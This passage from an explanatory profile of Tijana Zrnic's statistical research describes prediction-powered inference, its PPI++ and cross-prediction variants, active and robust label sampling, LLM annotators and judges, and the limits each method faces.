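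Survey theory also helps explain a mistake PPI users can make. Suppose a trial tests a writing course, and the language model marking the essays overrates the style taught in the course by 0.3 points. If the researchers estimate one average error from all the labelled essays and apply it to both groups, the correction cancels out when they subtract one group's average from the other's. The estimated effect is then 0.3 points too high. Correcting each group separately reduces this bias, but Mozer shows that extra labels do not. The AlphaFold analysis avoided the problem by using separate intervals for modified and unmodified sites.

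### When the predictions are poor

PPI always removes the model's average error, but with a poor model the correction is so noisy that the scientist would do better to ignore the predictions. In the example with 100 labels, a model that is wrong 30% of the time gives a margin of error of 0.108, wider than the 0.098 from the labels alone. Gronsbell and colleagues derived that, for a mean, PPI helps only if twice the covariance between predictions and outcomes exceeds the variance of the predictions. In the example, this means the model must be wrong less than about a quarter of the time.

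Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, addressed this weakness by giving the predictions a weight, λ. John Duchi is a statistician at Stanford, and the *Annals of Applied Statistics* published the paper in 2026. For a mean, the new estimate is

average Y over the labelled cases + λ × (average f(X) over the unlabelled cases − average f(X) over the labelled cases).

Setting λ to 1 gives the original PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the predictions. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, so the analyst can choose the value that minimises the variance:

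λ* = Cov(Y, f(X)) / [(1 + n/N) Var(f(X))].

The table applies this formula to the earlier example, with 100 labels, 10,000 unlabelled cases and balanced errors.

| Model's error rate | Best λ | Margin, labels only | Margin, PPI | Margin, PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.79 | 0.098 | 0.063 | 0.059 |
| 30% | 0.40 | 0.098 | 0.108 | 0.090 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.098 | 0.139 | 0.098 |

Even the good model gets a weight below 1. Of the cases it labels positive, 90% are positive, compared with 10% of those it labels negative. The share of actual positives therefore differs by 80 percentage points between the two groups instead of 100, and the best weight is close to 0.8.

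Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, turned this into a rule of thumb for planning studies. When unlabelled cases are plentiful, the number of labels needed falls by a fraction of roughly R², the squared correlation between predictions and outcomes. A correlation of 0.8, as with the good model here, reduces the number by about 64%, while a correlation of 0.4 reduces it by only 16%.

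PPI++ also made the method faster. For quantities such as the coefficients of a logistic regression, the original version had to test a grid of candidate values. With five coefficients and a hundred values for each, that grid has ten billion combinations. PPI++ instead finds the value that minimises a corrected loss and puts error bars around it.

The three researchers repeated the earlier applications. For galaxies, where the predictions were very accurate, PPI++ and PPI gave nearly identical results. The Amazon deforestation data had only 1,596 cases, so labelling more of them left fewer unlabelled. PPI eventually did worse than using the labels alone, while PPI++ did better than both.

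Mozer shows that for a mean, PPI++ also has the same formula as an older method, the "generalised regression estimator" from survey sampling. The complaint about credit is fairer here. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic wrote that survey methods do not use machine learning, but Mozer notes that the models in that literature can include random forests. Others also noticed PPI's weakness, and according to Gronsbell and colleagues, three research groups proposed adaptive weights at about the same time. Gronsbell and colleagues prefer an estimator adapted from earlier work by Chen and Chen. Like PPI++, it is never worse than using the labels alone in large samples, and they give conditions under which it beats PPI++ in regression.

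### The cost of tuning

According to the abstract of the PPI++ paper, the method's intervals "always improve on classical intervals". The theorems behind this claim apply as the number of labels grows without limit. Analysts turn to predictions when labels are scarce, but they then have to estimate λ from the same scarce data.

In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculated when this makes PPI++ worse than using the labels alone. If the data are normally distributed and the supply of unlabelled cases is unlimited, PPI++ does better only when the absolute value of the correlation between predictions and outcomes is above 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of labels. That threshold is 0.24 with 20 labels and about 0.10 with 100. When the predictions are pure noise, the best λ is zero, but the estimated λ almost never is, so PPI++ only adds variance.

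A second problem is validity, because the usual PPI++ interval treats the estimated λ as if it were known in advance. Mani and colleagues proved that an interval calculated this way is narrower than the classical one even when the PPI++ estimate is less precise. On the AlphaFold data, where the correlation was high (0.81), PPI++ intervals based on 20 labels contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than the classical intervals.

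Their remedy is cross-fitting. The analyst splits the labels in half, estimates λ on each half, uses it on the other half, and averages the two results. This removes the bias that tuning otherwise causes, and it brought coverage back to the level of the classical intervals. But each λ is estimated from half as many labels, and the minimum correlation for 20 labels rises to 0.35.

These results show that "always" was too strong, but they don't undermine the method. The gain from good predictions shrinks in proportion to 1/n and the loss from tuning in proportion to 1/n², so the loss soon becomes negligible. In a yes/no example, Mani and colleagues found that no method was best across the whole range of plausible model accuracy with 20 labels, but that PPI++ was with 50. They advise deciding beforehand how good the predictions are likely to be, because a very small set of labels isn't enough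 to estimate this reliably.

Even with a large sample, using a single weight for all the predictions can work poorly. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, constructed a case in which predictions rise with the outcome in one half of the population and fall as it rises in the other. The overall correlation is zero, so PPI++ gives the predictions zero weight. Using them only in the half where they rise with the outcome reduces the variance and keeps the estimate unbiased.

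Xu and Sun also write that the gains from PPI++ are often small or negligible in practice, citing Mani and colleagues. This overstates the evidence, since the gains on the galaxy data were large and Mani and colleagues found losses only with small samples or weak predictions. But Xu and Sun's example identifies a real limitation, because models are often reliable for some kinds of cases and unreliable for others. They respond by filtering the predictions, whereas Zrnic's later work on active inference changes which cases receive labels.

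## At Stanford: AI labels, human labels and a faculty post

After her doctorate, Zrnic went to Stanford as a Ram and Vijay Shriram postdoctoral fellow in data science. Her host was the statistician Emmanuel Candès, who co-wrote all five of her papers discussed below. In winter 2026 she became an assistant professor jointly in statistics and in management science and engineering (MS&E). According to Stanford University, she taught "Reliability and Validity in Artificial Intelligence" that spring and will teach it again in winter 2027.

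Stanford MS&E's *Tijana Zrnic joins MS&E as Assistant Professor* says she also spent time at an AI startup but does not name it. A Boston University biography lists her as a member of technical staff at Arena, which ranks AI models by users' votes. Anastasios Angelopoulos, her co-author on PPI, co-founded Arena. It is unclear whether Arena is the unnamed startup.

### Training and correcting with the same labels

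Scientists without a ready-made model for PPI can train one on some of their labels and use the rest for the correction. But then the model is trained on fewer labels, and the correction is noisier.

Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Cross-prediction-powered inference*, found a way to use every label for both purposes:

1. Divide the labelled cases into equal groups, or folds. Ten is a common number.
2. For each fold, train a model on the other nine.
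3. Average the predictions of all ten models over the unlabelled cases.
4. Measure each model's error on the fold it did not see, and subtract the average error from the result of step 3.

The estimate is unbiased because each error is measured on a case the model was not trained on. The margin of error is harder to calculate because the ten models share most of their training data, so their errors are not independent. Zrnic and Candès proved that the usual normal approximation still works if the predictions stabilize quickly enough as the training set grows.

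They tested the method on the Amazon deforestation data, in which 3,192 plots of land had reliable labels. With 319 of those labels, cross-prediction gave narrower intervals than either PPI with divided labels or the labels alone. The ends of its intervals also varied about a fifth less from trial to trial. On census data from California, PPI with divided labels did worse than the labels alone, while cross-prediction did better than both.

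The shortcut of training one model on all the labels and correcting it with the same ones gave narrower intervals on the deforestation data, but they missed the true value too often. This problem faded as the number of labels grew.

Like the original PPI, cross-prediction can produce wider intervals than the labels alone, as it did in simulations where the features had nothing to do with the outcome. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* describes a later variant by other researchers that adjusts how heavily the method relies on the unlabelled data. It also traces the rotation of folds to older work on cross-fitting, the technique that Mani and colleagues applied to PPI++.

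### Choosing which cases to label

PPI and cross-prediction both start from a random sample of labelled cases. In *Active Statistical Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2024) proposed spending the labelling budget mainly on cases where the model is likely to be wrong. Labelling only the hardest cases would bias the result, so the researchers give each case a probability of receiving a label, π(Xᵢ), and then decide at random. For a mean over n cases, the estimate is

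(1/n) Σᵢ [ f(Xᵢ) + (Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ)) · ξᵢ/π(Xᵢ) ],

where ξᵢ is 1 if case i gets a label and 0 otherwise. If a case had a 1% chance of a label and gets one, the model's error on it counts a hundred times, to make up for similar cases that were not so lucky. This keeps the estimate unbiased, provided that every case has some chance of a label. If all the probabilities are equal, the method is the same as PPI. The variance is

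(1/n) { Var(Y) + E[ (Y − f(X))² (1/π(X) − 1) ] }.

Large errors therefore matter most where labels are unlikely. The best rule makes π(X) proportional to √E[(Y − f(X))² | X], the typical size of the model's error on cases with features X.

For example, suppose a scientist has 10,000 cases and can afford 100 labels. The outcome is yes or no, and both are equally common. The model is wrong on 2% of the cases in one half of the data and on 18% in the other half. The square roots of these error rates are in a ratio of 1 to 3, so the best plan is to label about 25 cases from the easy half and 75 from the hard half. The 95% margin of error is then 5.6 percentage points, compared with 6.2 for random labelling, which would need 125 labels to reach the same margin.

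In practice nobody knows the model's errors in advance. For yes/no outcomes, Zrnic and Candès use the model's uncertainty, which is greatest when it predicts a probability of 50%. For numerical outcomes, they train a second model to predict the size of the first model's errors. They tested the method on a Pew Research Center survey about the 2020 US election, on the California census data and on the AlphaFold data from the original PPI paper.

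| Quantity | Labels saved compared with using labels alone | Labels saved compared with PPI |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of Joe Biden's messaging | over 85% | about 25% |
| Approval of Donald Trump's messaging | over 70% | about 25% |
| Relationship between age and income | about 80% | over 60% |
| Odds ratio for protein modification and disorder | over 75% | 20–25% |

The second column better measures the benefit of choosing which cases to label, because PPI used the same predictions. For the survey and the census, the first column also leaves out the labels used to train the models, which came from half of the available data and did not count towards the labelling budget. A team could hope for such savings only if it already had many labels, as a polling organisation with thousands of old responses would.

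For that team, Zrnic and Candès developed a sequential version, which retrains the model as labels arrive. They started with a model trained on only ten survey responses and updated it after every hundred new ones. This method needed 30–35% fewer labels than PPI. Without the updates, choosing cases by the poor model's uncertainty could be worse than choosing at random.

### When the uncertainty scores are wrong

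Active inference stays valid when a model misjudges its own uncertainty, but it can become very imprecise. If the scientist in the example mistook the easy half for the hard half and spent 75 of her 100 labels on it, the margin would grow to 8.5 points, which she could get with only about 54 random labels.

The 2024 paper reduced this risk by mixing the active probabilities with equal ones, often half and half. In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025), Li, Zrnic and Candès chose the mixture more systematically. They defined a path of sampling rules from fully active to fully random, all with the same budget. They then estimated the model's errors from an initial batch of labels and looked for the point on the path with the lowest variance.

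That search can go wrong too, because it relies on the same kind of error estimates as the active rule. If the active probabilities are proportional to the estimated errors, the search always recommends the fully active rule. Li and colleagues therefore suppose the error estimates could be off by a certain amount, and choose the point that does best in the worst case. The less reliable the estimates, the closer this point is to random sampling.

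On the Pew data, with a model trained on few responses, ordinary active inference did worse than random sampling, while the robust version did better than both. In three tasks where a language model labelled texts, the robust version was essentially never worse than either. According to the abstract, robust sampling "ensures" that the estimate is never worse than with random sampling. The theorem behind this holds for large samples and requires the analyst to find the best point on the path, which takes good error estimates. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on how much error the analyst allows for, and that how best to set this amount is an open problem.

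Sfyraki and Wang (2026) raised a different doubt in *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*. They reran Zrnic and Candès's code for the sequential survey experiment, changing only the mixture. Purely random selection gave slightly narrower intervals than the default half-and-half rule, and three other data sets showed a similar pattern.

This seems to conflict with the reported saving of 30–35%, but much of that saving probably came from updating the model rather than from choosing the cases. In the 2024 experiment, PPI had to keep the initial model trained on ten responses, while the active method kept updating its model. Sfyraki and Wang's survey result is an average of only ten runs, and it doesn't affect the savings in the table, where both methods used the same fixed model.

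Candès has also revised the method. In *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, Ma and Candès (2026) call active inference "brittle" when uncertainty estimates are noisy. They learn from data how a case's chance of being labeled should depend on its uncertainty, rather than assuming that twice the uncertainty should mean twice the chance. They also choose labels to suit the quantity being estimated. For an odds ratio, the 2024 method handles the two groups separately, which can leave too few labels for the group that contributes most to the uncertainty. In a test on chest X-rays that compared patients above and below 40, labels chosen with the new method were as informative as nearly three times as many random ones.

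### Language models as annotators

Social scientists increasingly use large language models (LLMs) to label texts. Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024), in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, adapted active inference to this work. They asked GPT-4o to label each text and then state the probability that its label was correct. They had people label mainly the texts with confidence scores at which GPT-4o tended to be wrong. They gave the LLM's labels an adjustable weight in the final estimate, as in PPI++.

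The team used 5,480 online requests that people had rated for politeness, 2,300 headlines about global warming and 2,000 news articles with a known political leaning. They estimated five quantities, each with about 500 human labels and a target coverage of 90%. In the table, a gain of 30% means that 500 human labels with the LLM were as informative as 650 without it.

| Quantity | Gain with chosen texts | Gain with random texts | Coverage with LLM labels only |
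|---|---|---|---|
| Link between hedging and politeness | 30% | −17% | 52% |
| Link between words like "we" and politeness | 319% | −8% | 69% |
| Link between affirming words and agreement that warming is serious | 103% | 14% | 0% |
| Share of left-leaning articles | 30% | 21% | 2% |
| Share of right-leaning articles | 64% | 61% | 90% |

The last column gives the strongest reason not to use LLM labels alone, because it shows that high agreement with people on individual texts doesn't guarantee a correct conclusion. GPT-4o agreed with people more often in the global-warming task than in the other two, yet its labels gave an association in the wrong direction.

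The comparison between chosen and random texts is less clear. The random version gave the LLM's labels full weight, while the version with chosen texts could reduce their weight when they were poor. The two negative gains may therefore be due more to the weighting than to the choice of texts. For right-leaning articles, the two versions were almost equal.

In the abstract, Gligorić and colleagues also promise conclusions "no less accurate" than those from human labels alone. They concede in the discussion that misleading confidence scores could make the conclusions less accurate, because the adjustable weight protects against bad labels but not against a bad choice of texts. Robust sampling was partly a response to this problem, and Li and colleagues tested it on GPT-4o labels from this study. The method also assumes that the texts represent the population of interest and that researchers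 can get a human label for any text they choose. Gligorić and colleagues warn that human annotators have biases and often disagree, but they advise against replacing them entirely.

### Guarantees for a whole data set

The methods described so far produce an estimate and a margin of error, but some researchers need the labels themselves, for example to train another model. In *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025) combine AI and expert labels to keep the average error across the data set below a chosen limit with high probability. With 10,000 images, an error limit of 5% and a probability of 95%, there is at most a 5% chance that more than 500 labels are wrong.

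1. The model labels every case and gives each label an uncertainty score.
2. Experts label a random sample, which shows how often the model is wrong at different levels of uncertainty.
3. For each possible cut-off, the researchers calculate an upper bound on the errors they would accept by keeping all AI labels below it.
4. They take the first cut-off at which this bound exceeds the limit. Experts label every case at or above it, and the AI labels stand for the rest.

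The method can try thousands of cut-offs without a correction like those in Zrnic's work on the winner's curse. The number of accepted errors can only rise as the cut-off rises, so the method can fail only if the bound is wrong at one cut-off, the first where the true error exceeds the limit.

The guarantee holds even if the uncertainty scores are poor, but the number of expert labels saved depends on their quality. Suppose a model is confident but always wrong about one group of images, and unsure but always right about another. Experts would then label the entire second group unnecessarily. Candès and colleagues reduce this waste by using a small set of expert labels to recalibrate the scores within each group. If several models are available, they also train a "router" that sends each case to the model most likely to save an expert label. This isn't always the most accurate model, since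 a model that is always right but unsure of everything would save no labels.

The 5% limit applies to the whole data set, including the expert labels. If the AI labels half of the 10,000 images, up to 10% of its labels can be wrong without exceeding the limit, and all of the mistakes could fall on one small group.

The method also assumes that the sample from step 2 represents the remaining cases. *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review* (Zhang, Huang and Jin, 2026) shows why this is a problem in pathology. The mix and appearance of cells change across a tissue slide, so a cut-off from one region may not suit the next. Their method has experts check a random 10% of each new batch and adjusts the cut-off as it goes. In tests, up to 70% of cells went without expert review while the overall error rate stayed below 10%. Another version controls the error rate for each cell type, which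 guards against high error rates on rare but important types.

### How much can an LLM judge save?

Dorner, Nastl and Zrnic's former adviser Hardt (2025) found a limit to such savings in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*. The paper is about LLM judges, which grade other models' answers. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, adding it to a set of human labels helps no more than doubling the number of human labels would. This is usually the case when a new model may be better than any available judge.

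A simple example shows where the limit comes from. Suppose a model and its judge each answer 90% of yes/no questions correctly, and the judge marks the model's answer as correct when the two agree. At best, the judge is wrong only on questions the model got right. The squared correlation between its marks and the truth is then 0.44, so by the rule of thumb for PPI++ it saves about 44% of the human labels. This best possible saving rises towards one half as both models approach perfect accuracy. At worst, the judge makes the same mistakes as the model, so it marks every answer as correct and saves no labels.

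The larger gains in the study by Gligorić and colleagues are consistent with this limit, because GPT-4o was labelling texts rather than grading a model as good as itself, and the researchers chose which texts people should label.

Rankings based on users' votes have a related limit. Arena publishes a "rank spread" for each model, from the best to the worst rank consistent with all the models' confidence intervals. Its announcement does not name the method's developers. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the top model on Arena's mathematics leaderboard could have ranked anywhere from 1st to 29th.

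They extended PPI to this setting, where a platform uses earlier votes to decide which models to compare next. Adding an LLM judge reduced the uncertainty in their experiments, and in synthetic tests the method cut evaluation costs by up to 53%. They also proved that with an imperfect judge, a platform must keep making some comparisons at random and asking people to vote on them. Better judges reduce the number of random comparisons needed.

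### Public statements

Zrnic set out her general views in a research statement for Rising Stars 2024, a programme for early-career academics in electrical engineering and computer science. She argues that people have adopted data-driven technologies much faster than researchers have understood them, which matters because the technologies influence decisions about hiring, lending and climate policy. But she writes that "the solution is not to abandon these technological advances". She wants researchers to develop principles that meet the needs of current practice and make the tools safe, reliable and ethical.

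She names three challenges: drawing reliable conclusions from imperfect AI outputs, understanding how AI and society affect each other, and building modern foundations for reproducibility. PPI and the work with Candès address the first, performative prediction addresses the second, and her research on selection bias addresses the third. She also asks what a desirable balance between AI companies' aims and society's values would look like, a question she took up a year later in her work on users who look ahead. Her statement does not discuss catastrophic risks from AI or take a position on regulation.
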